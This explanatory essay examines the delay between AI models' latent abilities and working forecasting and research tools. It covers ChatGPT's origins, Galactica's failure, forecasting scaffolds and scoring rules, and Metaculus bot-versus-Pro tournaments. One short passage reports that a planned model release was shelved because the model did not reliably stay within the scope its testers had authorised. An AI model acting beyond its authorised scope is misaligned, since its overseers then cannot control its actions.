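# The delay between what AI models can do and the forecasting, research and decision tools built on them

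## What is the gap between a model's abilities and a usable tool?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. These models can summarise reports, answer questions, write code and estimate the chance of future events. Offering such an ability in a form that people can depend on is a separate achievement, which often comes months or years later. The application lag is the time from the first model that could support a tool until the tool is usable, or used.

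Epistemic tools are meant to help people form accurate beliefs or make sound decisions. Examples include forecasting systems, research assistants, decision support and software for public deliberation. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) predicts that AI will eventually do much of the work of finding facts and making forecasts, and suggests that how quickly different institutions get this help may determine whether they have it when they make important decisions. The case for deliberately speeding up these tools also starts from the idea that timing matters.

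### From base model to working system

Training on raw text produces a base model, which continues whatever passage it receives. If the passage is a question, the model may write an answer or more similar questions, since both are plausible continuations. Developers turn it into an assistant by giving it a second, much shorter round of training on examples of instructions and good replies, and often on human ratings of its own answers.

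In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in his newsletter Import AI how little it can cost to make a model's abilities usable. Researchers at Stanford took LLaMA, a base model from Meta, and trained it on examples generated with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. They spent about $500 on the examples and $100 on the training. In a blind comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, beat the OpenAI model in 90 pairings and lost in 89. Training that cost $100 is unlikely to have created most of that ability, so much of it was probably already present in LLaMA. But Clark suspected that Alpaca had gained from imitating a far more expensive model, and one of his readers replied that Alpaca did less well on factual answers.

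A model's latent capability is what it could do with the right prompts, tools and light further training, whether or not anyone has yet got it to do so. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The same project often elicits existing abilities and adds new ones, and Forethought expects work on forecasting to do some of each. Forethought's post also gives an example of abilities that stay out of reach. A model trained to predict the stock market might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer would see only a list of projected prices.

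A model on its own gives one reply at a time. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model (prompts, search, memory, several runs, checks) that turns single replies into a working system. A forecasting scaffold might prompt the model to write search queries, fetch news articles, give the model summaries of them, prompt it ten times for a probability and take the median. None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Some developers use "scaffold" more broadly. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, applies it to all the code in a product other than the model, according to *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, a set of notes on a podcast interview.

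### Four stages and the lags between them

Four events mark the path from a model to a tool in use, and each pair of neighbouring events has its own lag.

| Stage | Event | Lag that ends with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A model with the latent capability exists | none |
| 1 | Someone demonstrates the capability | Elicitation lag (0 to 1) |
| 2 | A developer releases a product | Product lag (1 to 2) |
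| 3 | The intended users rely on it | Adoption lag (2 to 3) |

Application lag is the sum of the elicitation and product lags if it ends when a tool is usable, and the sum of all three lags if it ends when the tool is in use. The parts are worth separating because they call for different work. For example, better prompts will not help a forecasting system that has performed well for a year but that no ministry will buy.

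ChatGPT shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of stages. OpenAI's researchers posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, according to the essayist Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022, and by January it had 13 million unique visitors a day, according to The Conversation's *ChatGPT turns 1*. With GPT-3 as stage 0 and ChatGPT as stage 2, the lag is thirty months. But ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and with that as stage 0 the lag is less than a year. OpenAI had also opened GPT-3 to outside programmers by the summer of 2020, and counting that service as the product gives a lag of weeks. The adoption lag looks like two months at most, although visiting the site doesn't mean relying on its answers, a difference that matters a good deal for an epistemic tool.

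### Why the starting date is uncertain

Stage 0, when a capability is still latent, has no record comparable to the paper that usually documents a demonstration or the launch date of a product. A latent capability can be observed only once someone succeeds in eliciting it, and by then the model may be years old. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that people scoffed at the GPT-3 paper because the model was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor but had gained only moderately on benchmarks. Clark made a similar point about GPT-4 in Import AI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of what the model could do at its release, and he expected the cleverer uses to emerge over months and years.

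A demonstration sets a latest possible date for when a capability first existed. If a model released in June performs a task in December, the capability existed by June, and an older model may have had it too. The cleanest test is to run an old, frozen model, with weights unchanged since its release, inside a newer scaffold. If it succeeds, stage 0 came no later than the old model's release. A failure shows much less, because a better scaffold might still have worked. A careful experimenter also runs the old model in its original scaffold and a new model in both, to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

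### Scoring a forecast

The test needs a measure of success. Forecasting has a good one, since events eventually settle each question, and this makes it the easiest epistemic task on which to compare systems. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

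Suppose a system assigns probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20% to three events, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and their mean, the Brier score, is 0.18. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Easy questions produce low scores for everyone, so Brier scores are hard to compare across different sets of questions.

The forecasting platform Metaculus deals with this by comparing people who answered the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that its peer score builds on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. To get the peer score, Metaculus subtracts the average log score of the other forecasters on that question from the forecaster's own, then multiplies the result by 100. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, and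 it happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.92, so their peer scores are +49, +6 and −55. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

Under both measures, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. The log score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. By Metaculus' figures, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. Metaculus also averages scores over the time a question stays open, so late forecasts score lower. The peer score compensates for question difficulty, but it also depends on how good the other entrants are, so a bot whose peer score falls from one tournament to the next may have got worse or may have met stronger opponents.

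### What can spoil the frozen-model test

Most people use commercial models through the developer's servers, and the developer can change the model behind a name without telling anyone. So if an "old" model does better in a new scaffold, the model itself may have changed. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using weights they have downloaded, or dated versions that the developer leaves unchanged. The scaffold may also use a more recent model to rank search results or write summaries, in which case some of the performance is due to that model.

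Leaked answers are harder to keep out. Waiting for new events to resolve is slow, so researchers often test forecasting systems on past events that fall after the model's training data ends. A scaffold with web search can then retrieve a page that gives away the result. Forethought reports that preventing this is surprisingly difficult, because publishers update old articles with information from after their supposed dates. Halawi and colleagues, who built an early forecasting system on language models, allowed only a small number of websites with reliable dates, which shut the system off from most of the web. Mistaking a new page for an old one can give the model the answer, while the opposite mistake only leaves it with less to read. Like hidden updates, these leaks make stage 0 look earlier than it was.

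Price can also delay a tool. A scaffold that calls a model two hundred times per question may be affordable today but may have been far too expensive at the model's launch price. *Still So Early*, a personal newsletter essay, says that Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 gave "effectively the same performance" as Sonnet 4 at a third of the cost about five months later. This is an enthusiast's judgement, not a controlled comparison, but the cost of a given level of performance is clearly falling. Although a frozen model that passes a test at today's prices had the capability at its release, a tool built on it may have been too expensive to sell then.

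Models also differ in their context window, the amount of text they can take in at once. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, according to a commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, and Clark put GPT-4's at more than 25,000. A scaffold that places ten articles in one prompt cannot run on GPT-3, but that doesn't show whether GPT-3 could have weighed the same evidence in pieces. To find out, an experimenter has to redesign the scaffold for GPT-3, and the two models are then no longer tested with quite the same scaffold.

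A tool may be missing because nobody has yet built it, even though the model could support it (an application lag), or because no scaffold would make the model capable enough (a true capability gap). The two are hard to tell apart because the tool is missing in either case. In 2024 Forethought favoured systems that would write and resolve forecasting questions automatically, but worried that the models of the day were not quite good enough to make this easy. It also worried that a useful product might need a great deal of tedious work that would not carry over to later models. Such a product would fall between the two categories, since it would have been feasible but perhaps not worth building.

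No experiment can try every scaffold, so researchers can only infer a capability gap. That inference is fairly safe when several competent teams fail with the old model, using methods that succeed with its successor. People disagree about how much a scaffold can change the result. In the discussion under *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one commenter doubts that makers of commercial coding tools could raise scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, by more than the improvement from Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4. This is an informed guess about programming, where models get quick feedback from running the code, and it may not hold for research or forecasting.

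### How "overhang" changed its meaning

Writers on AI often describe unused ability as an overhang, a word that first referred to computers. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines it as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses it for machines that people could switch to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists. The worry was that powerful AI would arrive suddenly. AI Impacts reasons that if the hardware already exists, the first powerful system will probably come with many copies, whereas software that arrives before cheap hardware will stay expensive and rare for a while. Gwern later added, in the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, that neural networks make such a surplus almost automatic. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train and pennies to run, so anyone with enough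 hardware to train a model can also run many copies of it.

He wrote this under a post that already used the term more loosely, *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, published in July 2020 by the machine learning researcher Andy Jones. Jones used it for a period in which people could build transformative AI but don't, because nobody has realised that it is possible. He expected GPT-3 to set off projects a hundred times larger within months. Nine months later, he called his own post "shrill". He wrote that he still believed developers could spend vastly more, but that persuading the people with the budgets had proved much harder than he had expected.

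By 2023 the unused resource was the model itself. Clark used "capability overhang" in Import AI to mean the abilities of GPT-4 that no one had found yet, including harmful ones, and he attributed it partly to the longer context window. The phrase appears again in the title of Clark (2025), in *Import AI 438*, as "cyber capability overhang". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, uses the phrase differently. In the talk that Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality* summarises, he said that models can already do more than people use them for, and he blamed slow institutions and workflows more than ignorance of what the models can do. OpenAI's report on the capability overhang is also about use. Envisioning's glossary entry *Product Overhang* (2026) credits Cherny with a newer variant of the term, for the gap between what a frontier model can do and what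 current products get out of it.

Clark's overhang builds up before stage 1, Cherny's before stage 2 and Scott's before stage 3. Each is a stock of abilities at one moment, not a lag, and its size depends on both how fast new abilities arrive and how long each one waits. If models gain abilities twice as fast and developers halve the wait, the overhang stays the same size. A large overhang is therefore weak evidence that any particular tool is late.

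## Did ChatGPT reveal abilities that were already there?

Months before ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's customers could get much of what it did at launch from older models if they wrote their prompts well. But OpenAI had also trained the new model further on conversations, and its staff have given differing accounts of how much this added. If the older models lacked only an easier interface, better interfaces might also be enough to make current models useful for forecasting and research, but those tools may need training of their own if the training on conversations was essential.

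### Who could use the models, and at what price

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outsiders on 11 June 2020 through an API, a service that lets software send text to a model and get text back. OpenAI (2020) admitted only approved customers to this private beta and reviewed every application before it went live. It considered open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, especially easy to misuse. A general chatbot is that kind of application, so the 2020 rules discouraged outsiders from building a product like ChatGPT.

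The beta of OpenAI's API was free for two months, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* reported that from October, customers could choose between a small free trial and paid plans starting at $100 a month for two million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

GPT-3 was also awkward to use because it was a base model. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from OpenAI's Jan Leike, who worked on the problem. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might write about explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were one line of a web page. InstructGPT, which OpenAI built to fix this, replied that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

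To make InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people to write good replies to prompts that customers had submitted, and to rank several of the model's own replies from best to worst. It trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 so that its replies scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some customers had early versions from January 2021, and InstructGPT became the API's default a year later, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

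Access widened and prices fell before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 OpenAI dropped its waiting list, so any developer in a supported country could sign up (OpenAI, 2021). In September 2022 it cut the price of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, from 6 cents to 2 cents per thousand tokens (OpenAI, 2022). Analytics India Magazine (2022) reported that new users also got $18 of credit for their first three months. At the new price, that would pay for roughly 675,000 words.

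By then OpenAI also had a newer base model, GPT-3.5, which it finished in early 2022. According to AIwire (2022), OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 series on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Programmers could use versions of it for months before OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" on a web page. OpenAI did not offer programmers a ChatGPT model through its API until March 2023. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that it cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003, the strongest earlier version.

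### How new was the technology?

Three months after ChatGPT's launch, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people behind it for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work, said that on standard benchmarks the raw abilities of ChatGPT and its predecessors "don't actually differ substantially". Jan Leike, also at OpenAI, called it "not a fundamentally more capable model" and said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. In January 2023, ZDNet quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that ChatGPT's techniques were "not particularly innovative". LeCun worked for a competitor, but OpenAI's staff also described ChatGPT modestly, even though they had reason to praise it.

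OpenAI had already argued for the same view when it released InstructGPT, writing that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. As with Alpaca, the argument rests on how little extra training was needed, in this case less than 2% of the computing power and data used in the original training. But a small amount of training can change a model substantially if the data are well chosen. The comparison between models of different sizes is better evidence. OpenAI's raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model almost certainly knew less, but it had learned to do what people asked.

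Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, gave more credit to its training. He told Heaven that the team had added some conversational data without expecting a big advance, but that the data had "a big positive impact". In 2024 Schulman explained why to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The people who wrote and ranked examples for InstructGPT had the vague task of judging whether a text was completed in a helpful way. For a chat they already had an idea of what a helpful robot should be like, so their examples were more consistent and the model behaved more sensibly. In particular, it became better at recognising the limits of its knowledge.

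Schulman thought that another OpenAI model, trained on instructions by reinforcement learning and released shortly before ChatGPT, would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT if it had been given a chat window. It wrote well, including poetry, but was weaker on facts and on recognizing the limits of its knowledge. He thought outsiders could also have come close by training GPT-3.5 themselves, had OpenAI allowed it, but only after several rounds in which people corrected the model's output. These are one insider's guesses, made a year and a half later, but they suggest that dialogue training made the largest difference to factual accuracy and to recognizing the limits of knowledge, both of which an epistemic tool needs.

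The answer also depends on which earlier model ChatGPT is compared with. Fedus said that ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model, but OpenAI's announcements name GPT-3 as the base of InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 as the base of ChatGPT. OpenAI probably kept using the name InstructGPT for instruction models that it built on GPT-3.5. Compared with those models, ChatGPT revealed far more abilities than it added. Compared with the GPT-3 of 2020, it also benefited from two more years of work on the base model, including the training on code that made it good at programming. So only part of the thirty months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was a delay in turning existing abilities into a product.

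### What explains the jump in use?

Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, counted a million subscribers for GPT-3 within two years of its release. ChatGPT had a million users in five days, and MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million in January. The figures are not quite comparable, because many people used GPT-3 inside other companies' products without knowing it, but the jump is far too large for a difference in counting to explain.

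Marketing explains almost none of ChatGPT's early popularity. Willison (2023) quotes a report that many OpenAI employees did not notice the launch. Some who did placed bets on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The publicity came from users. Schulman recalled a Twitter feed full of ChatGPT screenshots in the days after the release. Word of mouth can explain how fast ChatGPT spread, but people share screenshots only of things they already find worth showing, so the cause of its popularity must lie in the product or the terms on which OpenAI offered it.

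Free access was probably necessary, but it cannot have been enough, because people could already try GPT-3 on free credit, and after the September price cut a question and answer totaling 300 words cost less than a cent. ChatGPT mostly removed inconvenience. Users no longer had to watch a balance or go through a website made for software developers. OpenAI had also never marketed its earlier models to the public.

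The chat window and the dialogue training are much harder to separate, because a chat window needs a model that can hold a conversation, and a model trained for conversation is of little use to someone who has to fit every request into a single prompt. Neither text boxes nor chatbots were new. GPT-3 had a web page, the Playground, where people could type a prompt and read the continuation, and Fedus had thought ChatGPT was unlikely to succeed because so many general-purpose chatbots had come before it.

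The closest thing to a controlled comparison is with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in the same week as ChatGPT. It belonged to the same GPT-3.5 series and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. It had no chat window, was free only up to a trial credit, and was used mostly by programmers. If Schulman is right that it came close to ChatGPT in ability, then the chat window and free access together account for most of ChatGPT's spread in the first weeks. The training may have mattered more later, when people decided whether to come back. Leike was more cautious, and answered "We don't know" when asked what had driven the spread.

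A new interface can therefore reveal demand within days, even for abilities that have been on sale for most of a year. The people who knew the model best underestimated that demand by a factor of at least ten. If few people use a clumsy forecasting or research tool, its builders have learned little about how many would want a well-designed version.

### Models that developers kept back

Part of the delay was deliberate. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 for seventeen months, although it had received tens of thousands of applications by September 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). It wanted to learn how people might misuse the model before admitting more users. In 2022, the company also tested its chat assistant on friends and family before deciding on a public release.

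GPT-4 is the clearest case from that year. Schulman told Patel that it finished training in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT with a weaker model. The public got GPT-4 in March 2023. Schulman said the first versions trained to follow instructions were sometimes amazing, but they made a lot up and occasionally produced "pretty unhinged outputs". Some of those seven months therefore went into making the model usable, which is a form of elicitation. Withholding a model adds to the application lag only once people could put it to good use, and outsiders can seldom tell when that is.

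When a developer withholds a finished model, the lag also depends on whether it is counted from the end of training or from the release. The developer can start building products on the model once training ends, but everyone else has to wait for the release. For a tool built on GPT-4, the lag is seven months shorter if counted from the release than from the end of training.

In 2026 the reasons for holding models back became more serious. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but planned to limit its full computer security abilities to a small group of testers (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). Later that month it shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within the scope its testers had authorised in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal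 safety tests, WSJ reports*). Limiting computer security abilities has almost no effect on a forecasting system, but shelving a model withholds every improvement it would have brought, including better forecasts.

### Why Galactica failed where ChatGPT succeeded

Fifteen days before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on tens of millions of scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. Meta presented it as a tool that could summarise the literature, write encyclopedia articles and solve mathematical problems, and put a free demonstration on the web. Within hours scientists were posting examples of confident nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space and references to papers that did not exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and found its answers wrong or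 biased but written with authority. Meta took the demonstration down after three days but left the model available for download.

ChatGPT made things up too. Schulman told Heaven that factual accuracy had been the team's biggest concern, but that they launched ChatGPT because their limited tests showed it was somewhat more factual than the models already available. OpenAI listed plausible but wrong answers first among its limitations. The company presented ChatGPT as a conversational model, and many people used it for poems, jokes, drafts and code, where a false statement does little harm or is soon noticed. Meta had offered Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge to people who could recognise mistakes in their own field and whose work depends on avoiding them.

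The two releases differ in other ways, so the promise cannot be the whole explanation. Galactica had not been trained on human feedback, and it stated falsehoods that ChatGPT might have hedged or declined to write. Meta also had more to lose. Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that a single factual error had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect a search engine to be right. In January 2023, LeCun gave the same reason why Google and Meta had no similar products. A large company with a reputation for reliable information may therefore be slower to release an epistemic tool than a small one with the same model.

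Galactica already had the easy web page and free access that helped ChatGPT, so a literature tool that fails as Galactica did needs better accuracy. OpenAI's launch post gives three reasons why accuracy was hard to improve. During reinforcement learning, the company had no source of truth to check the model's statements against. Training the model to be more careful made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Examples written by people could also mislead the model, because the right reply depends on the information the model has, which differed from what the writers knew. A chat window solves none of these problems. Being more factual than earlier chatbots was enough for a research preview, but scientists compare a literature tool with a database that lists only real papers.

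## How much of the progress in AI forecasting came from scaffolds?

Forecasts can be checked against what happened, so researchers can vary the scaffold and the model separately and see which matters more. The largest gain comes from a basic scaffold that fetches recent news, since even a strong model forecasts badly without it. A more elaborate scaffold adds about as much accuracy as six to twelve months of progress in the models. Most of the remaining improvement since 2022 probably came from the models.

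### GPT-4 and the first working system

Language models were poor forecasters in 2022. That year Zou and colleagues published Autocast, a set of questions from forecasting competitions, on which their system was right 65.4% of the time and the human crowd 92.8%. Yan and colleagues later reached 67.9% by retrieving news more effectively. GPT-4 was a much stronger model, but it also did worse than the crowd when Schoenegger and Park tested it in a forecasting tournament in 2023, though they had made little attempt to improve its forecasts. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues review this earlier work in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) and then try to make GPT-4 forecast better.

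They first tested 14 models without any news, on 914 yes-or-no questions that opened after the models' training data ended. Most scored around 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, or worse. The best was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, with a Brier score of 0.208. The human crowd scored 0.149. The team then built a system around GPT-4 with five parts:

1. **Search.** The model writes search queries for the question itself and for sub-questions. For an election, these might cover campaign finances and the economy as well as polls. The system sends the queries to two news services.
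2. **Filtering.** GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words. The system drops the weak ones, and GPT-3.5 summarises the others. The 15 most relevant summaries go forward.
3. **Reasoning.** A prompt tells GPT-4 to restate the question, give arguments for and against the event, weigh them, and make a first forecast. It then has to check that forecast for overconfidence and against historical base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened.
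4. **Fine-tuning.** The team gave a second copy of GPT-4 some further training on examples of good forecasting. They generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning about older questions and kept the 13,253 that beat the crowd without straying more than 15 percentage points from it. Their budget covered training on the latest 6,000.
5. **Aggregation.** The system collects three forecasts from the ordinary GPT-4 and three from the fine-tuned copy, then takes a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the extremes.

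The complete system scored 0.179. The team then ran an ablation, removing some parts and repeating the test to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 0.208 |
| With the reasoning prompts and averaging, but no news | 0.206 |
| With news search added | 0.186 |
| With fine-tuning added (full system) | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

The system closed about half of the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd, and news search accounted for two thirds of that improvement. Better prompts and averaging hardly helped when the model had no information about recent events. Fine-tuning added less than search, but it also worked on a weaker model. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with the same search scored 0.183, about the same as ordinary GPT-4 with search. So developers could have built a forecasting tool of this quality on GPT-3.5, with some light training,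 before anyone did.

The system also rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the evidence was strong, a problem that later builders learned to correct. Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training had made GPT-4 hedge. Because it hedged, the system did best against the crowd on questions where hedging is appropriate. When the crowd's forecast lay between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240.

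### What later systems added

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from a research lab at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system runs on o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It keeps the outline of the earlier design but changes almost every part. Most of the paper's ablations use 498 questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of questions from public data series and prediction markets.

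The biggest change is in how the system searches. In the earlier design, the developers fixed the procedure, so the model wrote all its queries before seeing any results. In agentic search, the model chooses each query after reading the previous results and decides when to stop. The Bridgewater system scored 0.1230 without search. Fixed search improved this to 0.1174, and agentic search with the same provider improved it to 0.1140. With a weaker search provider, fixed search reached only 0.1217, barely better than no search.

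That helps to explain why some earlier studies, including the one that introduced ForecastBench, found no benefit from search. Those studies used simple fixed searches and often gave the model the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a forecast. That price already reflects much of the news. On the market questions in ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues found that a model scored 0.116 with neither search nor price, 0.103 with the price alone, and 0.085 with agentic search alone.

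The need for search is clearest on events that have not happened yet. In August 2025 the team ran the system on open prediction markets and scored its forecasts on the 64 that closed within days. With search it scored 0.1002, slightly better than the market's 0.1111, although 64 questions are too few to tell the two apart. Without search it scored 0.3609, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

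The system runs ten agents on each question, and each does its own research. Averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. Averaging helps because the Brier score squares errors, so large errors count disproportionately. If a system answers 100% on half of its runs and 0% on the other half, the runs score 0.5 on average whatever the outcome, while their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

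A plain average of the ten forecasts was hard to beat. When the team gave all ten to another copy of the model and asked for a better one, the score worsened to 0.1168 because the model gave outliers too much weight. The system's supervisor instead looks for points on which the ten agents disagree, runs searches to settle them, and replaces the average only when it is highly confident in the change. This brought the score to 0.1125.

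The last step corrects the hedging that Halawi and colleagues had noticed. A formula called Platt scaling moves every forecast away from 50%:

log(new p / (1 − new p)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

The correction changes a forecast of 70% to 81% and one of 30% to 19%, and leaves 50% unchanged. It improved the plain average's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger gain than the supervisor's. The complete system also scored 0.1076, so it isn't clear how much of the supervisor's gain remains after the correction. The correction makes forecasts worse when the model is on the wrong side of 50%, so it only helps when the model's judgement is already sound.

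On the same questions, o3 off the shelf scored 0.1221, and superforecasters, people with a record of forecasting more accurately than almost everyone else, scored 0.1110. The difference between the superforecasters and the Bridgewater system could easily be due to chance. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market's 0.1106.

On the harder questions, with the scaffold's supervisor switched off, GPT-4o scored 0.1485 and o3 scored 0.1242. Switching models therefore improved the score by about 0.024, while the full scaffold improved on off-the-shelf o3 by only 0.007. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in the same pipeline, scoring 0.1412, possibly because the pipeline's developers had worked mostly with o3 and the scaffold may suit that model better.

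These tests use past events, so leaks of later information are a worry. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained such leaks, and found that removing suspect forecasts changed the score by less than 1%. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had seemed to beat every other model until they checked its searches and found that about 17% had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. Phan and colleagues' earlier claim of superhuman forecasting also rested on past questions, and according to Metaculus, Halawi could not reproduce the result on a different set.

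### Bots against professionals

Tournaments on future events avoid this problem. Since the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus has run a series of them in which bots (programs that forecast without human help) answer several hundred questions. A team of ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their track records, answers about a hundred of the same questions. Metaculus selects the ten bots that did best on the other questions, combines their forecasts, and compares the result with the Pros' forecasts combined in the same way. Because the bots are chosen on separate questions, none can be selected for getting lucky on the shared ones.

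The result is a head-to-head score, which is the peer score for two forecasters. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically assigned about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the Pros did.

Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, which act as a control. In the Q2 2025 tournament, these bots shared a prompt of about thirty lines and differed mainly in the model they used. Each generally searched for news, got five forecasts from its model and submitted the combined forecast.

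| Tournament | Bot team against Pros (95% interval) | Best simple Metaculus bot |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) | 4th |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1) | 6th |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) | 1st |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 (−28.63 to −11.41) | 2nd |
| Autumn 2025 | no Pro comparison | 10th |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 (−4.87 to 2.37) | outside the top 10 |

In the first four tournaments, the simple bots did about as well as anything competitors built. After Q2 2025, Metaculus concluded that the model was the most important factor and that prompts and infrastructure brought marginal gains. The results of the bot running GPT-4o support this. It came 4th of 55 in the first tournament, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, as rivals moved to newer models. The decline is clear even though Metaculus made small changes to the bot and OpenAI made some to the model.

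But most competitors did not use o3 in Q2 2025 because it was expensive, so the simple bot that came second had a better model than most of the elaborate bots it beat. The contest compared better models in simple scaffolds with weaker models in elaborate ones, and the better models won. It left open how elaborate scaffolds would do with the same models.

The autumn 2025 tournament gave better evidence on this question. Of 39 bot makers who responded to a survey, 34 used one of the strongest models available. Metaculus found that scaffolding choices made a much larger difference once nearly everyone used such a model. Spring 2026 was the first time no simple bot reached the top ten, and only one reached the top twenty.

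In the survey, prize winners called a model about 28 times per question, against 7 for the others, and bots with more sources of research tended to score higher. Many also limited how extreme a forecast could be, since one misreading at 99% can wipe out months of gains. These are correlations among a few dozen bots, so some are probably due to chance. When Metaculus itself changed only a bot's search provider, the scores hardly moved.

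Much of the remaining work was routine engineering. The maker of nostreambot, a free and public bot, reported that it lost 80 points on one question because of a single mistake with units, and about 150 points by missing ten questions. In Q2 2025 the Pros' lead was largest on multiple-choice questions, where the bots scored −32.9. A bug in widely shared code had affected eight of those questions until Metaculus relaunched them. By spring 2026 the bots had nearly caught up on multiple-choice questions and were slightly ahead on numerical ones, although both samples were small.

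The spring score was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but Metaculus warns against calling it a tie because there is too little data to conclude that the teams were equal. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, although many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored −0.26 in the summer, too small a change from spring to be meaningful. Only four Pros beat every bot that season.

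### Where the "nine months" comes from

In May 2026 Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The calculation has two inputs. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the top five bots with elaborate scaffolds beat the simple bot running the same model by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Meanwhile, the best models in simple bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

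5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 6 months, and 11 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 12 months

The middle of that range is nine months, which means that a good scaffold gives people forecasts today that are as good as those a simple bot would give them nine months from now. The nine months is not the time it took to build the scaffold.

The estimate of 5 to 11 points is probably too high, because Metaculus identified the top five bots after seeing the results, and in any large field some of the top bots are there partly through luck. The spring 2026 winner averaged 18.9 points with an interval from 15.2 to 22.6, so chance alone could move a bot by several points. A fairer test would pick the five bots on one set of questions and score them on another, as Metaculus does for its bot team. But luck can't fully explain the top bots' results, since three members of the Q2 2025 bot team, pgodzinai, manticAI and CumulativeBot, finished in the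 top ten again in spring 2026, after two more generations of models.

The figure of 0.9 points a month is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores of successive models, and the conversion to months depends heavily on it. If models had been gaining 1.5 points a month, the same advantage would equal only three to seven months of progress. Scores also jump when new models are released, so a scaffold may be worth much more time the day before a major release than the day after.

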